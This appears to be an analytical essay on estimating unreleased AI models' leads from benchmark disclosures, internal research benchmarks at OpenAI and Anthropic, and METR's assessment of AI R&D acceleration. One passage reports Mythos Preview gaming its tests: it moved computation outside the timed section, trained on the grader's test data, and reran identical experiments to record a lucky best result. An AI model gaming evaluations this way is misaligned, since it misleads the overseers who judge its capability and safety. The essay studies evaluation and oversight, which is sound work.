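Separate scores for four abilities would describe an unreleased model better than one overall score. A lead in agentic work has different consequences from a lead in abstract puzzles, even if both add the same amount to an index. But estimating four abilities takes more data, and labs often publish only a handful of scores for an unreleased model. If all those scores come from coding tests, estimates of the other three abilities will depend mainly on the calculation's assumptions.

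### How accurate scores can mislead

The scores a lab publishes can all be accurate and still lead outsiders to the wrong estimate. The table shows which direction the error usually goes and what information would reveal it.

| What the lab does | Effect on the estimated lead | Disclosure that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Trains toward its own tests | Too long | Scores on tests that outsiders hold |
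| Leaves out weak results | Too long | A list of tests fixed in advance, with every result |
| Uses more computing per answer | Too long if only the new model gets it | Reasoning setting, attempts and cost per task for both models |
| Uses better scaffolding | Too long if only the new model gets it | Both models' scores with the same scaffolding |
| Compares with an old model | Too long | The comparison model's date, and scores for current rivals |
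| Uses contaminated tests | Usually too long | Scores on new, unpublished questions |
| Uses flawed tests | Either | An audit, and scores without the faulty questions |
| Changes the scoring rule | Either | Results under both rules |

If a lab has always tuned its models to its own tests to the same degree, the old and new models benefit equally, and the measured gap between them is about right. The gap is too large if the new model was tuned more heavily. In either case, a comparison with another lab's models favours the lab that chose the tests, because the other lab never saw them.

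Leaving out weak results can greatly inflate the apparent lead. Suppose an internal model is as good as the public one, and a lab compares them on 25 tests. The measured lead on each test would average zero, with a typical error of three index points. If the lab publishes only the 11 best results, they will show an average lead of about 2.6 points, or more than two months, even though the lab reported each result accurately. Outsiders can treat a missing result as a warning sign only if they know the test exists. For example, the news site EconoTimes (2026) pointed out that OpenAI published no score for Astra on GDPval, OpenAI's own benchmark of economically valuable work, though the omission doesn't show that the score was bad.

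Extra computing during a test can be mistaken for a better model. In Epoch's early data, extended reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score by 4.4 points, equal to nearly four months of progress. If a lab tested its internal model with extended reasoning and its public model without it, the internal model would appear almost four months ahead even if the two were identical. Publishing the cost per task makes differences in computing easier to notice. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, reported that Astra cost $7.09 per task at its maximum setting, about 15% more than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and scored seven points higher.

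Scaffolding, also called a harness, is the software around a model that runs its tools and manages its memory. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI tests, ran Astra with two harnesses in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% with one that preserves the model's reasoning between requests. The second run cost less, at $19,000 against $26,000, so extra computing did not cause the higher score.

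Both scores are accurate, but OpenAI's announcement of the model, *GPT-6 Astra*, highlighted the 99.9%. On a test with a slope of 0.21, the ECI formula would convert the difference between the two scores into 30 index points, or more than two years of progress. That figure is absurd, partly because the formula is unreliable for scores so close to 100%. But an outsider who didn't know that the harnesses differed could make this mistake when comparing one model's 99.9% with another's 62.7%.

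Comparison models go out of date quickly. After May 28, anyone who still compared Mythos Preview with Opus 4.7 overstated its lead over the best public Claude model by 1.4 points, or more than a month. Labs also tend to compare new models with their own previous ones. In the same announcement, OpenAI reported that Astra scored 72.6% on a computer-use test in about 40 minutes per task, against 65.7% in 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. This shows progress at OpenAI, but it doesn't help estimate a lead over Anthropic.

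Flawed tests can reverse the order of two models. On one of Anthropic's biosecurity tests, Opus 4.8 succeeded in seven of ten cases and Mythos Preview in none. Anthropic believes that Mythos Preview mostly took a reasonable approach that the automatic grader wrongly marked as a failure. On another test, predicting how well RNA sequences would work, Opus 4.8 was the best Claude model at ranking all the sequences but worse than earlier models at ranking the top 5%. Anthropic considered the top 5% more relevant to practical use, so it added that measure and published both results. If it had published only one, outsiders' conclusions about which model was stronger would have depended on which result it chose.

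Public tests have faults too. Mantell and Stewart reported in October 2026 that Epoch, in its latest reviews, had verified one benchmark, found three flawed, and lacked enough information to judge four others. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 tests, including SWE-bench Verified, in which OpenAI found many faulty problems. But Epoch publishes its list, and its website lets readers build their own version of the index. Anyone who distrusts a test can leave it out and see how much the scores change, which nobody outside Anthropic can do with the AECI.

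### The case for private benchmarks

Labs still have good reason to use private tests, because a model's training data may include the answers to public ones. To avoid this, Anthropic took two of its biology tests from unpublished data belonging to Dyno Therapeutics.

Public tests can also saturate within months. Anthropic reported in May that Mythos Preview earned about 62% of the points on ExploitBench, which tests how well models write software attacks. By September, Astra had scored 100%, according to OpenAI. A lab with private tests can write harder ones whenever its models master the existing ones, and can design them around the abilities that most concern it. A public index is less flexible. Epoch's general index contains almost no cybersecurity tests, and it excludes tests that rate models by head-to-head contests because its formula needs scores between 0 and 1.

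These advantages are limited. Private tests also saturate, and Anthropic stopped reporting its automated AI research tasks because recent models had beaten the best human results on many of them. Keeping a test secret prevents its answers from leaking into the training data by accident, but engineers can still tune a model toward a test they use every week. Secrecy also keeps outsiders from finding grading errors like the one that affected Mythos Preview.

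An outside organisation can run a private test that the lab doesn't control. Dyno, for example, graded the models' RNA designs itself. On its other test, the model could submit its predictions to Dyno only once per attempt, so it couldn't use the score to improve its answers. A lab could have an unreleased model tested this way without either side revealing its secrets. Such a test would be most useful for estimating a lead if the current public model took it under the same conditions.

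## Benchmarks of research work inside OpenAI and Anthropic

The labs draw some of their private tests from their own AI research. These internal research benchmarks consist of tasks such as speeding up training code, finding out why an experiment crashed, or watching a training run for problems. Each task needs a way to tell success from failure, and many come with an estimate of how long a skilled person would take.

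An internal research benchmark can show a lead that may not appear on public tests. A model that had improved mainly at running experiments in a lab's own code might gain little on a public index with many mathematics and general-knowledge tests. The internal tasks can also be hard enough that the best models still fail about half of them, which leaves room to measure further improvement. They test the skill that matters most if unreleased models help to build their successors.

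OpenAI and Anthropic have both published results on how well their models do research work. OpenAI measures its agents on real tasks that they still often fail, but the tasks change every month. Anthropic gave successive models the same tasks until the tasks became too easy.

### How OpenAI judges its agents

OpenAI estimates how often coding agents succeed at the work its researchers give them throughout the day. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) explains the method. OpenAI uses an AI classifier to determine whether the agent completed each task, and groups the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. It leaves out tasks with an uncertain outcome and any point on its chart that represents fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

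Leaving out tasks with uncertain outcomes could change the success rate a lot. If 30 of every 100 tasks had no clear outcome and agents succeeded at 46% of the rest, counting all 30 as failures would lower the rate to 32%, and counting them all as successes would raise it to 62%.

In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) gave new estimates of how often agents finish tasks without human intervention:

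| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that OpenAI used an updated method for this comparison, so these rates do not continue the September series.

Success also varied widely with the kind of work. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code for running and serving models. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported the second figure as a 75% failure rate. That probably overstates the failures, because it includes tasks that agents finished after a researcher stepped in. In September, OpenAI reported that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks of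 the previous six months had involved at least one intervention. An agent that needs one correction during a six-hour task may still save its user most of a day.

The rates cover only the work that researchers choose to delegate. Through August, high-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), researchers whom OpenAI interviewed for the November report still criticized the agents' research judgment but said that Codex had helped generate key pretraining insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. A model could therefore contribute to research in ways that its success rate on delegated tasks would barely reflect.

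### Anthropic's research suite

Anthropic's suites are closer to an ordinary benchmark. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it had one suite of six tasks and a second, supplementary suite. The system card for Mythos Preview gives results for five of the six tasks and for the second suite, with thresholds that equate some scores to hours of skilled human work.

| Test | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Threshold |
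|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up kernels, the small programs that run on AI chips | 252× | 190× | 399× | 200× = 8 hours; 300× = 40 hours |
| Forecasting time series (error, lower is better) | 5.71 | 5.8 | 4.55 | below 5.3 = 40 hours |
| Speeding up language-model training | 17× | 34× | 52× | above 4× = 4 to 8 hours |
| Training a four-legged robot (score) | 19.5 | 21.0 | 30.9 | above 12 = 4 hours |
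| Writing a compiler for a new language (complex tests passed) | 69% | 66% | 77% | 90% = 40 hours |
| Second suite | 0.604 | 0.612 | 0.65 | 0.6 |

Anthropic built the suite to rule out danger, since a model that failed the tasks probably lacked the skills needed to speed up AI research dramatically. Passing them proves much less, and by April every recent model passed nearly all of them. The company wrote that the suite no longer provided evidence that its models fell short, although Mythos Preview had not reached the 40-hour threshold on the compiler task. It had also stopped reporting tasks scored between 0 and 1 that no longer separated recent models. With Opus 4.8 in May, it stopped reporting the automated tasks altogether.

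The suite is saturated as a pass-or-fail test, but most of its scores can keep rising, since a 400-fold speedup can still become a 500-fold one. The individual tests are too erratic, however, to confirm or contradict the AECI's estimate that the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was worth roughly six to seven months of progress. About ten weeks separated Opus 4.5 from Opus 4.6, and the change in each score over that time gives a pace for that test. At that pace, the step to Mythos Preview was worth about six weeks of progress on language-model training (comparing speedups as ratios), 11 months on the second suite and 15 months on the robot task. On the other three tests, Opus 4.6 did worse than Opus 4.5, so there is no pace to use.

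The scaffold could also matter more than the model. Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speedup on the kernel task with an experimental scaffold. This was more than double its speedup with the standard scaffold, and higher than the 399-fold speedup Mythos Preview achieved with the standard scaffold.

Stronger models also find more ways to cheat. In the language-model training task, Mythos Preview moved the calculations to a part of the program that the test did not time. In the forecasting task, it found the grader's test data and trained on them. Anthropic had not seen either trick in these tests before, and it excluded the affected runs. A lab that missed such tricks would overestimate the lead of a model that was better at finding them.

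Mythos Preview did something similar in ordinary work. After one optimization task, it ran about 160 more experiments, mostly repeating identical code to get a lucky measurement. It recorded 7.473 microseconds as a new best, although its stable median was about 7.58. The difference is small, but a test that scores a model's best run rewards this behaviour.

Anthropic relied mainly on its staff's daily experience when it judged that Mythos Preview was not close to replacing its researchers and engineers. In a survey of 18 employees, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffolding. METR had found that a similar earlier survey provided little evidence, partly because of its size and framing.

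A test by outsiders also suggested a real improvement. *Section 2*, an online summary of the system card, describes an unpublished machine-learning task on which Mythos Preview rediscovered four of five key insights and Opus 4.6 rediscovered two. With only five insights, two equally good models could differ by at least this much in Mythos Preview's favour about one time in six.

### After the suite saturated

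For the later Mythos models, Anthropic's case drew on many more tests. When METR assessed Mythos 5.1 in September, Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and made an employee available for an interview. METR also ran a few tests of its own over ten business days. In one, Sunlight, the model carries out open-ended research and writes a report. Another, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, is a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model quickly.

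METR judged Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", largely because of the Speedrun result and information from Anthropic. This ranking doesn't convert into months, but METR's observations give a minimum release lag. They date from September 23, and Anthropic released the model on November 9, so an early version existed almost seven weeks before release.

Anthropic also began to publish a different measure in September. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI. To build it, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and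 a separate Claude model rated how automated they were. By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt, under human supervision.

Anthropic's index measures how much work staff have handed over to models, which depends on habits and trust as well as the models' ability. A company could raise its score by persuading reluctant teams to use a model they already had. Comparing Anthropic's 26% with OpenAI's 46% therefore doesn't show which company is ahead.

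### Converting success rates into months

OpenAI's figures are easier to convert because they are success rates of the same kind at two dates. The calculation uses the logistic curve from the ECI formula with time in place of capability, so the logarithm of the odds of success rises by the same amount every month.

In March, agents completed 23% of tasks, which is odds of 0.30 (23 to 77). In October, the odds were 0.85. The natural logarithm of the odds rose by 1.05 in seven months, from −1.21 to −0.16, or 0.15 a month.

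Suppose OpenAI then disclosed that a hidden model completed 60% of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided. Its odds would be 1.5, with a logarithm of 0.41, which is 0.57 above October's. Dividing by the monthly pace gives:

months ahead = 0.57 / 0.15 = 3.8

| Hidden model's success rate | Months ahead of October |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.1 |
| 60% | 3.8 |
| 70% | 6.7 |
| 80% | 10.3 |
| 90% | 15.7 |

The longer, four-to-eight-hour tasks offer a partial check. Their success rate rose from 13% to 35%, a slightly faster pace of 0.18 a month. At that pace, the same gap of 0.57 would take 3.1 months. A model that was really 3.8 months ahead should complete about 52% of these tasks. If OpenAI disclosed 60% on the shorter tasks and only 40% on the longer ones, the 40% would imply a lead of little more than one month, and outsiders would have reason to doubt the 60%.

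On the fitted curve, agents reached 35% on two-to-four-hour tasks in July and on tasks twice as long in October, so the task length at which they reached 35% doubled in about three months. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that METR's time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but later estimates for the period since 2024 are close to OpenAI's figure.

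The horizons are much further apart. Extrapolating OpenAI's October rates to shorter tasks gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours, while METR measured at least 16 hours for an early Mythos Preview. The models differ, but the tasks are probably the main reason for the gap. Work inside a lab depends on unfamiliar code and on knowledge that researchers may not have written down, and OpenAI counts a task as unaided only if nobody intervened. It is therefore safer to compare how fast the horizons grow on the two measures than how long they are.

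The result can also be expressed in index points. The strongest OpenAI model on Epoch's index rose from 158.6 in March (GPT-5.4 Pro) to 169 in October (GPT-6 Astra), a gain of 10.4 points. Over the same period, the log-odds of success on research tasks rose by 1.05, so the tasks behaved like a benchmark with a slope of about 0.10, between the slopes of WeirdML and ARC-AGI. A 60% success rate would then correspond to a lead of 5.6 index points, or 4.8 trend-months at 14 points a year. This is longer than 3.8 months because OpenAI's models gained points faster than the long-run trend between March and October.

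### Why the estimate is weak

A curve with two unknowns passes exactly through any two points, so the fit can't show how noisy the rates are or whether the curve has the right shape. Small errors in the rates change the estimated lead a lot. A hidden model at 60% would be 6.3 months ahead if the true rates were 26% in March and 43% in October, but 2.3 months ahead if they were 20% and 49%. Two points also can't show whether the pace changed between them. If most of the improvement came after researchers began using Astra, the current pace is faster than 0.15 a month and the lead is shorter.

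The tasks changed too, and OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have altered what they delegate. Between January and August, agents did notably more monitoring of training runs, a task at which they succeed 79% of the time. For example, if agents did only monitoring and serving code, shifting a tenth of all tasks from serving code to monitoring would raise the overall success rate by 5.4 percentage points. The conversion would count that as about six weeks of progress, although no model had improved.

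Changes in which tasks researchers delegate can also hide progress. OpenAI found that researchers were handing over longer and more high-level tasks, and grouping tasks by length corrects for only part of this. The effect may be largest for an unreleased model, because researchers with access to it would naturally save their hardest problems for it. Its 60% success rate could then represent a much larger lead than the same rate on October's tasks.

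The tools and budgets around the models also changed. The median researcher used a little over $600 of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 in October, at list prices. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI said that the recent increase could reflect more activity, more expensive models, and changes in model behaviour and harnesses. Some of the higher success rate may therefore come from agents using more computing on each task. Customers could get much of that improvement from models they already have by paying for more computing.

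The comparison's baseline is also unclear. October's 46% combines whichever models OpenAI's researchers used that month, which may include unreleased ones. The 3.8 months would be a lead over that mix, and the lead over OpenAI's best public model could be longer. The comparison also included no models from outside OpenAI. A public Claude model might have scored 60% on the same work, in which case OpenAI's unreleased model would have no lead over the industry.

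Finally, the curve assumes that success can approach 100%, but some tasks may be impossible without a person, for instance because the agent lacks a permission or the request omits a necessary fact. If agents could never complete more than 80% of tasks unaided, the same 60% success rate would imply a lead of 4.6 months, and with a ceiling of 70%, it would imply 5.9 months. The ceiling affects the estimate more as the hidden model's success rate approaches it, so the last rows of the table above are the least reliable.

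Given these problems, a score of 60% supports an estimate of "a few months" but is not precise enough to distinguish two months from six.

### What would fix it

OpenAI could remove most of these problems by freezing a set of tasks. It could take several hundred from October, save the code and files that each one started from, and run every model, including the older ones, on all of them with the same harness and budget. Anthropic had to retest an older model, Opus 4.6, and update its scores after discovering that its tests had limited some models to a shorter context (the amount of text a model can work with at once) than they could handle.

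The set would have to be fairly large. With 100 tasks, the 90% range around a lead of 3.8 months runs from less than one month to almost seven. With 1,000 tasks, it runs from about three months to five. Both ranges treat the two models' errors as independent and the pace as known exactly, and uncertainty about the pace would widen them.

Human baselines would replace the estimated task lengths with measured ones, as Wijk and colleagues did when they timed people with relevant expertise. They would also help to estimate the highest achievable score. If researchers who had not worked on the project could finish only 70% of the tasks from the same instructions, a model at 60% would be much closer to human performance than its score suggests. One attempt at each of 100 three-hour tasks would take one person 300 hours, or about seven and a half weeks of work.

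OpenAI already has fixed tests of research ability. Its system card for GPT-5.2-Codex lists MLE-bench-30, which has 30 tasks, and PaperBench-10, which has 10. Both sets are too small to measure a lead of a few months, but they allow models to be compared on identical work.

A frozen set also becomes less useful as agents approach the maximum score. At the pace of March to October, agents would go from 46% to 90% in about 16 months, and sooner if progress accelerated. The lab would have to introduce a replacement before then and run some models on both sets to link them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported for METR in November that the research skills of public models were also becoming harder to measure.

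### Research tasks or a composite index?

Success on a lab's real work is more relevant than a composite index to concerns about AI speeding up AI research. An index also rewards skills that may contribute little to research. Many of its tests are nearly saturated, while OpenAI's agents, at 46% and 35%, have plenty of room to improve.

The index is much easier to check than the labs' internal benchmarks. Outsiders can rerun many of Epoch's public benchmarks, but they cannot inspect OpenAI's sessions or learn how often its classifier is wrong. Anthropic's suites are also hard to check from outside, and METR pointed out that the company's February risk report relied substantially on such non-public evidence. The index also averages over many tests, so one faulty grader or an unusually good scaffold has less effect on the result.

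Publishing both measures for the same models would make each more useful. OpenAI's November report has a section on its own version of the ECI, so the company could do this. If an unreleased model were four months ahead on both the index and frozen research tasks, each result would support the other. A lead of one month on the index and ten on the research tasks would suggest either that the model is unusually good at research or that OpenAI had tuned it to its own tests. Running a rival's public model on OpenAI's tasks and on similar outside tasks would help distinguish these explanations, because tuning would leave the rival far behind only on OpenAI's tasks.

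## METR's outside assessment of Anthropic, November 2026

Outsiders cannot check most of a lab's internal results. In 2026 METR, which measures time horizons, saw some of the private data behind Anthropic's claims. It published a critical review in May and a much larger assessment in November. METR estimated how fast Anthropic's models were improving, which determines how many months a score gap represents, but it did not set out to measure any unreleased model's lead.

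### The staff survey behind the February risk report

In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Its models had saturated most of the relevant tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modestly better scaffolding and tools.

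METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that this evidence was inadequate. The lowest probability an employee could choose was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 45% had to give the same answer as someone who thought it was 1%.

Five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations. It objected that Anthropic had followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, and that people may feel more pressure in a conversation than in a survey. One of the five never directly answered the question, and METR noted in its original review that Anthropic had counted this as a "no".

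The wording may also have influenced the answers. Employees could see from the survey's title and first line that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a danger level, and the table with the crucial question covered capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR also doubted that employees could judge such things accurately, because its own randomized trials with software developers had made it sceptical of people's reports of how AI affects their work.

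METR also objected to the argument itself. Anthropic had tried to rule out full automation of AI research, but METR pointed out that progress could speed up dramatically without it. For example, AI might write all the code and run and analyse every experiment while people only chose the direction of the research.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use with no credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of science. METR would probably have disagreed if it had only Anthropic's original report to go on. An unreleased model has no record of public use, so a reviewer has to depend much more on the lab's evidence.

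METR recommended a larger survey with neutral wording and an option such as "below 1%". It also suggested tracking earlier signs of acceleration, such as how efficiently the company's algorithms use computing power. Anthropic redacted nothing from the May review, although it had the right to veto publication.

### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

The second investigation ran from August 12 to October 29. According to Bot Mutiny's news report *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff. METR took no payment, but Anthropic provided free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

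METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, figures on training compute, and forecasts for a future model. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that this was more access than METR expected, even though Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR neither requested nor received hands-on access to the unreleased models during this assessment.

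METR also learned when each model became available to most employees, so it could place a model that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as the public ones.

### How METR arrived at "about twice as fast"

In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task has a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. METR wrote that it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 times or 3 times.

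The main public evidence is Anthropic's private index, the AECI. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

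That assumption determines how far apart the index places the strongest models. For example, stretching the top of the scale by 50% would raise the estimate from 1.9 to almost 2.9 without changing any test result.

Including the unreleased models raised the estimate. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the earlier figure at about 1.7 and notes that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump when the Mythos models arrived and no change in the pace of progress. The newer internal models kept improving after the jump, which makes a lasting acceleration more likely.

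A jump may still be part of the explanation. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong forum thread, redrew METR's chart without the Sonnet models, Anthropic's mid-sized series. A jump at Mythos followed by a pace 1.63 times the old one fit the data quite well.

### A late start or help from AI?

When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other labs do.

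Another LessWrong post, *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, argues that Anthropic simply sped up later than OpenAI. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, but Anthropic's did not do so until late 2025. The public ECI also shows Anthropic's speedup. Each lab's pace doubled once, rather than the industry frontier's doubling twice, so both labs may have benefited from the same advance, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, at different times.

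This would help explain the 1.4, since the industry's earlier pace already included OpenAI's speed-up. It also agrees with METR's view that causes other than AI assistance probably played a large role in late 2025. But METR judged that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the pace has doubled, the simplest reading is that AI adds 80% of the old pace and everything else adds 20%.

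METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but substantially uncertain about the 80% figure. Anthropic's staff also disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the largest factor. The timing of the speed-up fits nostalgebraist's explanation well. METR's reasons for preferring AI assistance as the current cause are mostly not public.

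### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the November assessment, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. According to METR, Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

The redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts for future models. For instance, METR could tell readers that there were no clear bottlenecks to further acceleration over the next year, but could not show them the analysis. It acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal. The redacted evidence was also inconclusive, since much of it had several plausible interpretations.

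Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving capabilities and safety work. METR noted that it could lose future access to companies if it criticized redactions.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check, but defended the redactions by saying the details were commercially sensitive. Three weeks earlier, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) had presented outside evaluators as the remedy for this problem, because they see what the company cannot publish and report their reasoned conclusions.

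That arrangement is better than relying on the lab alone, because METR controlled its own methods and conclusions. But the AECI estimate is the only major part of the case that outsiders can examine in any detail, and by itself it is compatible with almost no acceleration.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The assessment also let METR compare Anthropic's public and private statements. According to the public version of Anthropic's August risk report, AI had sped up the company's research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded two, although it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low.

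METR calculated from the private report's figures that one leading indicator, a measure that should show a change before benchmark scores do, implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public statement was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it would also have been accurate if the figure had been 1.2. Readers could not tell whether the figure was close to 2 or well below it. The 0.03 difference between 1.97 and 2 is also far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates. The 1.97 comes from a different indicator than the AECI's 1.9 and from data up to July, so it is not a second measurement of that figure.

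The number mattered because two is the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the larger assessment, agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

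### What a faster pace does to a lead

dprkay reports that the recent trend on METR's chart is about 29 AECI points a year. Dividing by 1.9 gives an earlier pace of about 15 points a year. If an unreleased Claude model were six points ahead of the best public one, its lead would equal 4.7 months of progress at the earlier pace, but 2.5 months at the recent pace.

In METR's chart, two unreleased models, Model 2 and Model 3 Early, are 1.6 to 1.7 points above public models with the same dates. By dprkay's calculation, that is about three weeks of progress at the recent pace. At the earlier pace, it would be between five and six weeks.

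If a lab releases models on a steady schedule and keeps each one internal for two months first, its unreleased progress amounts to about 2.5 points at the earlier pace and almost five at the recent pace.

METR's estimate of the acceleration is uncertain, so the lead is too. If the true acceleration is between 1.5 and 2.8, the six-point gap represents between 3.1 months of current progress (at 1.5) and 1.7 months (at 2.8). The wider range, from 1.1 to 2.9, affects the lead differently because changing the scale changes the gap as well as the pace. The next table assumes that the alternative scales differ only in how much they stretch or compress scores above the level Anthropic had reached in October 2025.

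| Scale above the October 2025 level | Acceleration | Size of the gap | Months at the old pace | Months at the recent pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed | 1.1 | 3.5 points | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 | 6 points | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Stretched | 2.9 | 9.2 points | 7.2 | 2.5 |

The lead is the same every time when measured against the recent pace. An outsider should therefore divide by the recent pace where possible, even if nobody is sure how much faster it is than the old pace.

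That is how long Anthropic itself needs. A rival still improving at 15 points a year would take 4.7 months to gain six points, but Anthropic would also improve in that time. If both kept improving at the same rates, the gap would grow from six points to almost 13 in half a year. METR's estimate of 1.4 for all developers suggests that the industry has sped up less than Anthropic, although part of the difference may be due to when each lab adopted reasoning models.

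### Faster staff, faster research, faster models

A reported speed-up at a lab can refer to how quickly employees work, how quickly the lab discovers better training methods, or how quickly its models improve. The speed-up in employees' work is usually the largest of the three, and it can be several times the speed-up in model improvement.

A survey of Anthropic's staff put the productivity gain from Mythos Preview at about fourfold. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a literal fourfold gain would mean that Anthropic values its AI tools as highly as having every technical employee work four times as fast without AI, in meetings and thinking as well as coding. The post describes such a large effect as very unlikely, and says that if it were real, advanced AI would probably arrive much sooner.

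Employees may have been estimating how much AI sped up certain tasks rather than their work as a whole. Suppose tasks that used to fill half the working week now take two hours each instead of eight. An employee could truthfully report doing those tasks four times as fast, but would finish the whole week's work only 1.6 times as fast.

The amount of code gives another estimate. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that this almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain. Kwa (2026), of METR, calculated that if a line of code was as useful as before, the increase still implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, though others at METR disagreed.

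The gain in research output from extra code depends on how much code limits research. In one simple model, research output is a weighted geometric mean of the code people write and everything else they do. Eight times as much code doubles the output if code has a weight of one third, and multiplies it by 2.8 if code has a weight of one half. The gain is smaller if the extra code is mostly less useful.

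By October, Anthropic employees voting with emoji in informal Slack polls estimated that the best internal model sped them up about 12-fold on average. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains how the three speeds are related. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Models improve because labs use more training compute and because researchers find methods that get more out of it. If growth in compute has not sped up, better methods must account for the whole acceleration. To double the overall pace, methods would have to contribute three times as much as before if they used to supply half of all progress, or 2.5 times as much if they used to supply two thirds.

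Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so working faster does not speed up discovery by the same factor. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, in which case the pace of discovery rises with the square root of the speed of labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra takes discovery to be two to three times as fast, which requires labour to be four to nine times as fast. The same assumptions can be run in the other direction, from staff to models:

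| Speed of staff | Pace of discovery | Pace at which models improve |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 2 times | 1.5 to 1.7 times |
| 9 times | 3 times | 2.0 to 2.3 times |
| 12 times | 3.5 times | 2.2 to 2.6 times |

So even if staff literally worked four times as fast, models would not improve twice as fast. This fits Anthropic's estimate for Mythos Preview. Cotra adds that faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up needed to sustain a doubled pace grows over time and may now be about tenfold.

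That is close to the 12-fold figure from the Slack polls, but the agreement only weakly supports either number, because the polls were informal and the square-root rule is a convenient assumption. If experiments depended more on computing power than on labour, staff would have to work even faster to produce the same result.

### Anthropic's own threshold

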